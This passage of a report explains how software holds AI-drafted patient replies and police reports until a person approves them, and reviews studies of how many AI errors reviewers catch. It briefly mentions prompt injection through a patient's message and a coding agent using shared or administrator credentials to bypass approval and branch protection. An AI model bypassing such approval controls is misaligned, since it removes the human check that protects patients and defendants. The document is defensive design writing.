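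## How software holds a draft until someone approves it

All these rules assume that an organisation can hold back a text until someone approves it, which is the purpose of release control. In the clinic, release control can ensure that the system never sends an unopened draft and that the patient receives exactly the text the clinician approved, but it can't make the clinician read the draft.

### States and transitions

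Programmers usually start by giving each text a state and listing the permitted moves between states, an arrangement called a state machine. The clinic needs five states. A text starts as a draft, goes under review when a clinician opens it, becomes approved when she accepts it, is released once the system has sent it, and is withdrawn if the clinic takes it out of use.

| From | To | Who or what may trigger the move |
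|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Draft | The drafting service, when a patient's message arrives |
| Draft | Under review | A clinician who may approve this kind of reply |
| Under review | Draft | The same clinician, by requesting a new text or passing the draft to a colleague |
| Under review | Approved | The clinician who is reviewing it |
| Approved | Under review | The software, after any change to the text, recipient or attachments, or when the approval expires |
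| Approved | Released | The sending service, after it has checked the approval |
| Draft, under review or approved | Withdrawn | A clinician or supervisor |
| Released | Withdrawn | A clinician or supervisor, who must also send a correction |

No row in the table takes a text straight from draft to released or moves it closer to the patient just because time has passed. The last row offers less protection than the others. The clinic may be able to remove a released reply from the patient portal, but a patient who has already read it may act on it, so the correction is necessary.

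A system can also use these states to direct difficult drafts to particular reviewers. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a design for plain-language medication instructions given to patients after a consultation. Automated checks look for missing safety warnings and for doses or times that contradict the patient's medication data. If a check fails, the text waits for a reviewer with the right expertise, who approves it, rejects it or requests changes, and records the reasons. Texts that pass can skip human review, so only the flagged ones are advisory. A clinic that wants a person to see every draft could use the same checks to choose the reviewer. Jerry and colleagues haven't tested the design with users, so it is unclear whether the checks would flag the right texts.

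### Permission to send

A clinic can give the drafting service an account that can only create drafts. A separate sending service holds the credentials for the patient portal and accepts only approved replies. If the model produces a command to send a message, the command fails because the account lacks permission. Instructing the model never to send anything without approval is weaker protection, because the model may not follow the instruction and a patient's message can contain text that changes what the model does.

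A team at Johns Hopkins University separated drafting from sending even further for testing. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, describe a tool that ran inside the institution's firewall with no connection to the live health record. It could draft replies to real messages, with most identifying details masked, but had no way to send them to a patient. A working clinic has to connect drafting to sending, and the software must check for approval at that connection.

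Shared logins defeat the separation. An AI agent that works in the clinician's browser under her login can press every button she can, and the log will show her name, so the agent needs its own account. For risky messages, the system can also require something from the approver that the agent doesn't have, such as a fingerprint or a code from her phone.

### Approval of one exact version

An approval has to apply to a specific text, not just to a message number. Suppose a clinician approves a reply that tells a patient to take half a tablet, and a colleague then changes it to one tablet. If the record contains only "reply 20481: approved", the system will send the new dose even though the clinician approved the old one.

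The common solution is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The system stores the hash when the clinician approves the reply, computes it again just before sending, and compares the two. The hash should cover the recipient and attachments as well as the text, because an accurate test result can do harm if it goes to the wrong patient.

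Any edit should cancel the approval, even if it only corrects a comma. This is stricter than the European guidelines on AI-generated text, which one law firm reads as requiring a new review only after a material change. A program can't reliably judge whether a change is material, as a lawyer can afterwards. Deleting the word "not" removes only three letters but reverses the advice. The strict rule adds little work, since a clinician who fixes her own typing error only has to approve the reply again. Regenerating the draft must also cancel the approval, because a model can produce a different answer from the same instructions.

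The release check can then be quite short:

```
release(draft):
    lock draft against changes
    approval = latest approval record for draft

    # every "stop" unlocks the draft and logs the reason
    if draft.state is not "approved":              stop
    if approval is missing or cancelled:           stop
    if approval has expired:                       stop
    if approver may not approve this kind of text: stop
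    if hash(text, recipient, attachments)
            differs from approval.hash:            stop

    send the locked version
    set draft.state to "released"
    log the time, the hash and the approver
```

The lock prevents anyone from changing the reply between comparison and sending. The expiry check helps keep outdated replies from being sent, which a hash can't do. If a new potassium result arrives an hour after the clinician approves a reply, the reply may be wrong even though its text hasn't changed. A system can let approvals lapse after a few hours, or cancel them when a relevant part of the chart changes.

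A record of the approval might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Draft and version | Reply 20481, version 3 |
| Hash | 7c1f…e09a (shortened) |
| Recipient | Patient 5530, through the portal |
| Approver and role | M. de Boer, general practitioner |
| Opened | 10:02:10 |
| Approved | 10:03:41 |
| Changes to the AI's text | Yes; version 1 kept |
| Sources on screen | Patient's message, medication list |
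| Drafting system | Name of the model, version 12 of the instructions |
| Cancelled | No |
| Released | 10:03:42 |

The first four fields and the time of approval establish who accepted what, and for whom. The other fields give an investigator indirect evidence of whether a review took place. Keeping version 1 shows what the AI wrote and what the clinician corrected.

### Ways around the control

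Release control works only on text that stays inside the system, so copying and pasting is the easiest way around it. Software can disable copying or allow it only after approval. Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police reports from body-camera recordings, mostly takes the second approach. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer must sign an acknowledgement before copying the whole narrative, but can copy up to 250 characters at a time without signing, until the total reaches half the draft. This is convenient for an officer who needs one quotation, but it also allows an officer to copy five 250-character passages from a 2,500-character draft before anyone has vouched for them. Software cannot stop someone from retyping a draft or photographing the screen, so a written rule has to cover those cases.

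Exported files have a similar weakness, because a PDF of a draft looks like a PDF of an approved letter. The system can block the export of unapproved text or print "draft" across every page. Automatic transfers between systems are easier to overlook. If the patient portal displays everything in the chart, saving a draft there makes it visible to the patient. Software can prevent this if someone has labeled the draft and set the portal to exclude it.

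People often forward unapproved drafts without meaning to bypass review. For example, a nurse sends a draft to a colleague for an opinion, and the colleague mistakes it for the final version and passes it on. If the nurse shares a link instead of a copy, the colleague sees the current version and whether it has been approved. A mail filter can also stop marked drafts from leaving the organisation. Software can't control what the nurse reads to a patient over the telephone, so only policy can set limits on that.

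Bulk approval lets a clinician accept forty replies at once. Software can easily prevent this by requiring her to open and approve each reply separately, but it can't give her the time to read them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the time it takes to review one properly, and *C* is the time the reviewers have. If a clinic receives 300 drafts a day and each needs two minutes of review, its clinicians need 600 minutes. If they have only 400, either 100 drafts go unreviewed or the average review time falls to 80 seconds.

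Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis and mainly applies it to institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit material and AI makes submissions easy to produce. The number of messages a clinic receives depends more on how many patients it has, but the arithmetic is the same on any given day. A clinic could cap the number of approvals per hour, so that excess drafts would wait in a visible queue instead of being rushed through unnoticed. Management would then have to hire more staff, have the AI draft fewer replies, or let patients wait.

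Designers create a gap when they let software approve a draft by default after a delay, and they can close it completely by leaving out the timed release. Timers are harmless if they return a task to a person. At UC San Diego Health, for example, the AI had up to four minutes to draft a reply to a patient's message. If no draft arrived in that time, the doctor saw the message without one. Policy still has to provide for absences, because a reply that needs approval may otherwise sit unread while its clinician is on holiday.

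Reviewers may also lack the source material. The Johns Hopkins tool displayed the patient's message next to the AI's output, but the doctors, nurse, care partners and others who tried it wanted more information about the patient to assess the output. A system can show the relevant parts of the chart and block approval if they fail to load, but it can't establish that the source is right. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical records (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), describes a dictated instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which one speech-recognition system transcribed as at least ten minutes. A reviewer who compared a note with that transcript would find that they agreed. She would need the recording or a good memory to catch the error, and a rule requiring her to reject whatever she can't verify.

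### Four working designs

Working systems apply these ideas unevenly, partly because they hold back different things.

| Design | Who approves | What waits for approval | Where the control is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request on a protected branch | A second programmer | Adding a change to the main code | Administrators may be able to bypass it |
| Draft reply in a health record | The clinician who sends it | Sending the message | One click serves as both approval and release |
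| Ambient clinical note | The clinician who saw the patient | Adding the note to the record | Many products rely on copy and paste |
| Draft One | The officer who reports the incident | Copying the text or submitting the report | The officer may paste the text into another company's system |

Software development comes closest to the full model. Programmers keep the current version of a program in a main branch and make their changes in separate copies. A pull request is a proposal to add a change to the main branch. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, a team can protect the main branch so that nobody can add a change until someone other than its author has approved it. A protected branch could supply the mechanism that the State of Georgia's rule on AI-generated code lacks, if the state deploys code only from that branch.

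The underlying system, Git, already identifies every version by a hash, so tying an approval to a version is easy. But GitHub cancels an approval after a later change only if the team has turned on that setting. Otherwise a programmer, or a coding agent with access to the same branch, can get a harmless change approved and then add something else. Administrators can often bypass the protection unless the settings forbid it. This is useful when a broken program needs an urgent repair, but it also means that an agent running with an administrator's credentials can bypass the protection.

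In health record systems, the doctor approves a draft by sending it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at UC San Diego Health that, like the one in Groningen, lets doctors start from the draft or a blank reply. The doctor edits and sends the text from the same window, so nobody has a chance to change it after approval, and a stored hash would add little. The record logs when the doctor selects the message, starts a reply and sends the reply, so a hospital could fill in most of the times in the sample approval record without new software.

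By default, the San Diego system adds a notice to the reply: "Part of the message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name. This tells the patient about both the AI and the review, which many disclosures don't do. But one of the AI drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce already ends with the notice, including the name of an employee of the software company, so the claim of review was there before anyone could have reviewed the draft. If a doctor sends such a draft without reading it, the patient receives a false assurance of review that was added by the software, not the doctor.

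In that example, the draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept only the first sentence and recommended starting with an examination. The notice under her reply was accurate, but it would have looked the same if she had sent the draft unchanged. Software could do better by writing the notice when the doctor approves the reply and including "and edited" only if the final text differs from the draft. The word "reviewed" would still be accurate only if the doctor had checked the draft.

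Ambient clinical notes start from a conversation instead of a written question. A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews and approves the note before it enters the health record. In one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues summarise, most products required the clinician to copy and paste the note into the record. Such a product can't check what the clinician changes after pasting, and the health record may have no way to identify the text as AI-written.

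One recording can produce a referral or a letter to the patient as well as the note. Each needs its own approval, because a letter can leave out something that the note contains. The clinician can check each draft against her memory of what the patient said, but by the end of the day she may remember less, and the recording may be gone. Products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it leaves anyone who later doubts the note with nothing to compare it with. Keeping the recording at least until the clinician has signed seems a reasonable compromise.

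### Draft One and the missing first draft

Like the clinician, police officers who use Draft One attended the event that the software describes. The tool transcribes body camera audio and turns the transcript into a narrative. Where the audio lacks a necessary fact, the draft may contain a placeholder marked "[INSERT]", and an officer who tries to submit the report with a placeholder still in it gets an error message. The officer can clear the error by either filling in the placeholder or deleting it. Departments can also have the software insert obvious errors that the officer must remove, or require a minimum amount of editing.

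The officer signs off by typing their name under a statement that each department can reword. In the standard version, the officer states that they have "reviewed the report in detail", believe it accurately represents their recollection, and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports at least three times.

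After the sign-off, the next step depends on the department's records system. In Axon's own system, the report goes to a supervisor for review. If the department uses another company's system, the officer copies the narrative and pastes it there. In that case, the draft exists only in a browser tab and disappears when the officer closes it. The officer can still change the pasted text, and Axon's software cannot cancel the sign-off.

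The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, obtained the account of the bug and other documents about the tool through public records requests. EFF (2025) found that Draft One saved neither the AI's first draft nor later versions. Apart from changes to settings, the logs recorded only that an officer had requested a draft or signed the statement, so nobody could tell afterwards which sentences came from the AI or how often officers corrected them. Some departments couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 because each contained a disclosure that mentioned Draft One.

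Axon had not answered EFF's request for clarification when the investigation was published, but its representatives had already defended the design at a roundtable. A product manager said the company deliberately didn't store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague compared the tool to a word processor, whose users don't have to save every draft either. EFF objects that a word processor records one person's thinking, while a Draft One report combines an officer's work with the output of a company's software.

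EFF has the stronger argument. If a report claims that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the first draft may be the only evidence of whether the officer saw it or the AI inferred it from the audio. Axon's concern still has some basis, because a defence lawyer could present a transcription error in the draft as the officer's earlier statement, even though no officer had vouched for it.

California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which SB 524 added, addresses both concerns. A police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, but the draft does not count as the officer's statement. The report must name the AI program and disclose its use. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct", which requires more than Axon's standard wording about recollection. The agency must also keep an audit trail that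 identifies who used the AI and any footage it drew on. The governor signed the bill on October 10, 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025).

When he did, EFF pointed out that departments would have to get Axon to change the product, have officers save the first drafts themselves, or stop using the product. Axon seems to have changed it, since the contents page of the May 2026 user guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". In a newsletter about its AI products, Axon (2025) had already announced usage reports that count the drafts each user generates. Supervisors can use these counts to see who used the tool, which EFF had complained they couldn't do, but the counts don't show what anyone corrected.

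The California law requires agencies to keep the first draft, which it defines as the initial text that the AI alone produced. With Draft One, an officer can discard that text, add details and generate another version. As the law is worded, the agency must keep the discarded text but not the version on which the officer based the report. Officers can also generate a narrative without any footage by dictating or typing details. The software doesn't store those details, so the audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some. A careful department would keep every generated version and the officer's input.

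The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is simpler. In force since May 7, 2025, it requires a disclaimer in the report and a certification that the report's author has read and reviewed it for accuracy. It doesn't require the agency to keep the first draft. Both states' police-report laws require disclosure even after human review, unlike California's rule on patient messages, which drops the disclaimer once a clinician has reviewed the message. Requiring both makes sense for a document that may help to convict someone. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses any police narrative written with AI, but it can hardly enforce that refusal if a department neither discloses the AI's involvement nor keeps a record of it.

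Neither state's law requires the planted errors or the minimum editing, so each department decides whether to use them. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), as introduced, would have required agencies to publish which of these settings their software offered, whether they used them, and whether employees could turn them off. The Senate passed an amended version 28 to 0 in February 2026, but the House killed the bill on March 6 by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). A defendant in Utah can therefore learn from a police report that AI helped write it and that an officer checked it, but the state's AI law doesn't require the department to disclose whether its software would have let the officer sign the draft unchanged.

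## How many errors reviewers catch

Release control can ensure that patients receive only text that a clinician has approved. How much safer this makes them depends on two quantities. Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain an error, and let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those drafts whose error the reviewer notices and corrects. If the clinic sends every draft after review, the share of released messages that still contain an error is

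residual error rate = *p* × (1 − *d*)

If 5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch half of them, 2.5% of the messages that go out are wrong. This calculation may understate the error rate because it assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct drafts.

A clinic can't determine either quantity from its own records, because a draft with a missed error looks the same in the log as a draft that had no errors. To measure *d*, researchers have to know which drafts are wrong before reviewers see them, or compare the finished texts with an independent source such as a recording.

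### Four wrong drafts among eighteen

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply. They edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained known errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises the design.

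Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four faulty replies. One had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, as a stomach bug.

On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician caught all four. Five noticed that the reply about the child did not identify the diabetic emergency.

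Nonetheless, 95% of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy, and 80% said they reduced cognitive workload. Fewer considered them empathetic (75%) or accurate (70%). Fifteen of the 20 physicians thought the drafts were safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply that contained an error. A hospital that judges its drafting tool by surveying staff could therefore be badly misled.

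The study was small, with 20 physicians and four errors. If seven of 20 physicians catch a particular error, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate among similar physicians runs from about 15% to 59%. The four errors were also not a random sample of model errors, and it is hard to say what an average over a mistyped drug name and a missed emergency means for a clinic whose drafts contain other kinds of errors. Still, if physicians normally caught nine errors in ten, a group of 20 would be very unlikely to have missed most of these.

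The simulated setting could have distorted the result in either direction. The physicians had no real patient to harm and no history with the people in the messages, which may have made them less careful. But they presumably knew that researchers would examine their replies, and they didn't have to fit the task between appointments. Neither summary names the model that wrote the drafts, but that matters less here than it would for an estimate of *p*, because the researchers already knew which drafts were wrong.

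The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, because some physicians might have missed the diabetic emergency even if they had started with a blank reply. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes such a comparison for diagnosis. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o produced diagnostic suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in some. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis agreed with them 55.8% of the time if the suggestions were displayed and 38.8% if they were hidden.

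So physicians often make the software's mistake without having seen it. The gap of 17 percentage points is consistent with automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. The assistant also helped overall, since the correct diagnosis was among the physicians' top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the affiliations listed on the paper. Some of the physicians in Biro's study who missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis might therefore have missed it on their own. This can't explain the mistyped drug name, because a physician starting from a blank reply would have had to make the typo herself.

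### Why edits don't measure detection

Few hospitals can run such a test, but all of them can count edits to AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, which measures how much the final reply differs from the draft, among the common metrics in this field. The share of drafts that clinicians edit is not a detection rate, because a clinician may edit a correct draft, or edit a wrong one and leave the error in.

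For each of the four wrong drafts in Biro's results, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the text unedited and at least 65% missed the error, so at least a fifth must have changed something in the draft but left the error in place. In a log, all of them would appear as reviewers who had engaged with the text.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a commercial AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes, and the vendor could supply editing figures for 960 of them. Physicians left 14.9% of those 960 notes entirely unedited. The median share of words they changed was 9.0%, and the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

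Some of the 14.9% of notes left unedited probably went unchecked, but a physician who reads a correct note carefully should also leave it alone. The physicians in the pilot rated 356 drafts for errors and reported no concerns about 68% of them. If those drafts were typical, physicians edited more than half of all notes despite reporting no errors in them. The ear, nose and throat specialists are the extreme case. They gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with editing figures, about four times the figure for family doctors.

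The ratings also give a rough value for *p*. In 5.3% of the drafts, the physicians found an error that they thought could do serious harm if left uncorrected. They could report only the errors they noticed, so the true share may be higher.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Clinicians had produced the notes with two commercial AI scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. The researchers sorted the edits into 713 units, each of which could involve several kinds of change. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of style, such as more polite or more cautious wording, appeared in only 7.2%.

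Clinicians clearly read these drafts for their content. In one of the study's examples, a clinician corrected a dose of "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 milligrams. In another, a clinician changed "cramping" to "cramping at night", which makes the note more useful but doesn't imply that the draft was wrong. Additions like this may explain why physicians at Davis edited so many drafts they had no complaint about. Guo and colleagues can't tell how many errors survived, because they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited.

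Edits still provide some information about errors. *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) reports the oncology simulation in which some of GPT-4's drafts were dangerous. The six oncologists rewrote drafts more heavily when they considered them more harmful, which suggests that reviewers act on the dangers they recognise. But the same oncologists judged the harm, so if one of them missed a danger, the draft would have counted as harmless with few edits.

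Edit figures are probably most useful for spotting changes over time, which is how Taylor and colleagues propose to use them. If a clinician who used to change a fifth of the words now changes almost none, either the drafts have improved or she has stopped reading them. Someone has to check a sample of her notes to find out which.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

The most impressive figure in favour of human review appears in a paper by O'Kane and colleagues that reviews AI tools for clinical records. In a passage about clinicians who edit and approve drafts, the paper credits human review with reducing clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reader could easily conclude that clinicians catch nearly nine errors in ten.

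The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. The researchers carefully transcribed each recording and compared every later version of the note with that transcript. The speech recognition software of the time turned sounds into words and didn't compose text. A professional transcriptionist corrected its output before the physician saw it.

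| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's corrections | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's review and signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are the share of notes with at least one error that could plausibly change the note's interpretation and so affect the patient's care. The transcriptionists removed all such errors from 77% of the affected notes, and the physicians did so for 47% of the rest. Most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% therefore came from the transcriptionists, whose job was to correct text and who worked from the recording.

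The physicians' 47% is somewhat better than the one third in Biro's simulation, as one would expect, since they had dictated the notes themselves. But some physicians seem to have signed notes without reading them. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, she left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, which were the easiest errors in the study to see, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

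Zhou's study remains good evidence that review can work when the reviewer has the source, the time and no other task. It is weaker evidence that review works for AI drafts, which are usually checked only by a busy clinician. Zhou and colleagues warned that errors may increase if hospitals move editing from transcriptionists to clinicians who can't review their notes adequately. A hospital that cites the 7.8% while cutting its transcriptionists would remove the step that achieved most of that result.

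### False statements, missing facts and changed minds

A single detection rate also combines failures that have little in common. Reviewers sometimes accept a false statement, overlook a missing fact, or change their own view of the right answer because of the draft.

False statements are the easiest errors for reviewers to catch, because they appear on the screen and can be compared with the chart, but reviewers still miss them. One signed note in Zhou and colleagues' sample described a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass". Both the transcriptionist and the physician missed the error, although the phrase is odd enough to make a careful reader stop. A plausible false statement, such as last year's vaccination advice, has no odd wording to alert the reviewer, who must already know it is wrong or decide to look it up.

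In another of Zhou's examples, a physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed". The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither reviewer restored it. The result looked like a normal order to take the drug every four hours, so to notice the omission, the physician would have had to remember what she had said or consider what such an order should contain.

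Omissions are also more common than fabrications in AI notes. The physicians at Davis reported omissions in 18% of drafts and fabricated content in 11.5%. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes were fabricated and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were wrongly left out. However, 44% of the fabricated sentences were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. By this estimate, serious fabrications and serious omissions occur at similar rates.

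If a draft persuades the reviewer, she finds nothing to correct. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this by asking 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggested sentences from a 2022 version of GPT-3 that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Participants given suggestions in favour of social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for it, and critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction.

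The assistant also affected the opinions people gave afterwards. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few participants noticed that the suggestions were slanted. Even among those who held the opposite view, only 30% did, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Laziness doesn't explain the whole effect, because participants who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post still leaned towards the assistant's side in their writing.

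The experiment differs from clinical practice. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant and a topic on which many people have no firm opinion, and the shift in the survey was small by the usual statistical standards. A doctor with years of training presumably has firmer views about chest pain than most people have about social media. However, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help, whereas a clinician who starts from a draft sees a complete answer before forming her own.

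Chen and colleagues' study was closer to clinical use. Oncologists first answered messages from fictional cancer patients themselves, and later edited GPT-4's drafts for other messages from the same set. The replies they wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The mix of content in the edited replies didn't differ measurably from that in the drafts, but it differed clearly from that in the oncologists' own replies. The edited replies contained more explanation and self-care advice, and less often included an instruction to come in or an action the doctor would take.

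This can happen even if neither the drafts nor the edited replies contain a false sentence. Some of the change may be good for patients, since busy doctors rarely have time to explain a side effect at length. The drafts also made the doctors more consistent. Two oncologists answering the same message by hand agreed on what to include barely more often than chance, but with drafts they agreed moderately well. Still, an oncologist who would have asked a patient to come in, but instead approves a draft about managing the symptom at home, has made a different medical decision. The difference for urgent visits was less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of replies that the researchers compared.

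Counting missed errors can't reveal such a shift. A hospital could look for it by having clinicians answer a sample of messages without a draft and comparing how often they call patients in with and without one. For messages with serious symptoms, it could also have clinicians record their decision before they see the draft.

### Rare errors

Better models make fewer errors, but reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They had volunteers look for a tool among other objects on a noisy background, a task similar to looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When one image in 100 did, they missed about 30%. This is likely because people who rarely find anything learn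 to stop looking sooner.

A clinician with a queue of mostly correct drafts is in a similar position, and Biro and colleagues suggested that the many good drafts in their simulation may have made the physicians less attentive. But errors were not rare in the simulation. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were wrong, and the physicians still missed two thirds of the errors, so something other than rarity must account for much of the failure. If rarity does reduce detection in text, physicians would catch less than a third of errors in a clinic where one draft in 20 is wrong.

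The effect may not carry over in full. The volunteers could recognize a tool by sight, but a clinician has to compare a dose with the chart to see that it is wrong. Catching the error therefore depends less on how long she looks at the message than on whether she checks it at all, and she can make a habit of checking every dose, however rarely one is wrong. She may also notice errors while reading the message for other reasons, such as adjusting its tone. If the draft omits a fact, searching it for longer wouldn't help.

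Written drafts pose another problem because, unlike the suitcase images, they come from a tool that the reviewer gradually learns to trust. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers staged one, three or five failures, so the result doesn't depend on a particular model. Participants could then bid to use the tool on further tasks, each paying 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one failure, 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five.

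It is sensible to rely more on a tool that fails less often. The experiment measured only how willing people were to rely on the tool, not whether they overlooked errors in its output. To test for the rarity effect in text, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same errors at different frequencies, for example in one of every five drafts for one group and one of every 200 for another. This would be expensive because the second group would have to read a great many drafts before the researchers had enough errors to count.

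### A thousand drafts

Suppose the clinic's software produces 1,000 drafts. The first row of the table uses an error rate close to the one for serious errors at Davis and the detection rate from Biro's simulation. The second row assumes that a newer model makes a tenth as many errors and that reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch only 10% of them. No study has measured that detection rate. The last two rows change one quantity at a time.

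| Share of drafts with an error (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Wrong drafts | Caught | Sent to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/3 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 91% | 50 | 45.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 1/3 | 5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Patients are much better off in the second row than in the first, although the reviewers perform far worse. Even if the second row's reviewers caught nothing, only five wrong messages would go out, compared with 33 in the first row. To get down to five through review alone, reviewers would have to catch 91% of the errors in the older model's drafts. In Zhou's study, the transcriptionists and physicians together cleared 88% of the affected notes.

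The benefit of review shrinks accordingly, from 17 errors caught per 1,000 drafts to one per 2,000. A clinic with 300 drafts a day would catch an error about once a week. Whether this is worth the effort depends largely on which errors remain. If the newer model no longer mistypes drug names but still mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, the error caught that week could be one that would have killed a patient. A better model may also leave mainly the errors that are hard to spot, which would lower the detection rate even if reviewers read as carefully as before.

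At low error rates, the assumption that reviewers never spoil a correct draft starts to matter too. Each false alarm, in which a reviewer wrongly changes a correct passage, can put an error into a message that had none. If *f* is the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil in this way, the residual error rate becomes

*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose reviewers spoil one correct draft in 1,000. With the older model this hardly matters, because per 1,000 drafts they add about one error and remove 17. With the newer model they still add about one but remove only 0.5 on average, so patients receive more errors than they would without review. This isn't a forecast, because neither *f* nor the 10% is known. But it shows that a hospital can't assume review always reduces errors, and should count the mistakes its reviewers introduce as well as those they catch.

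### Errors in unaided human writing

A clinic can use the residual error rate to argue for or against AI drafts only if it compares that rate with the error rate of clinicians who write without them. The clinicians' rate is roughly known for the wording of notes. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found 0.45 errors per 100 words in clinicians' typed notes. Their dictated notes had 7.4 errors per 100 words before correction and 0.3 after the physicians signed them. Corrected dictation was therefore about as accurate as typing, though the figures come from different notes and include many trivial slips.

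Notes written by clinicians often leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems discussed in conversation were never written down. When researchers compared AI notes with clinicians' notes, the AI left out less but added more irrelevant or fabricated detail. Switching to AI drafts may therefore replace one kind of error with another, and a clinic that counts only fabrications would underestimate the benefit.

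There is much less evidence on replies to patients. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and ten by doctors. The raters found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, but with so few replies they could have missed a large one. If clinicians writing unaided made a serious error in 1% of replies, and AI drafts after review had the 0.45% rate from the example, researchers would need about 3,700 replies of each kind to detect the difference reliably, and someone would have to check each one against the patient's chart.

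## Interface features meant to improve checking

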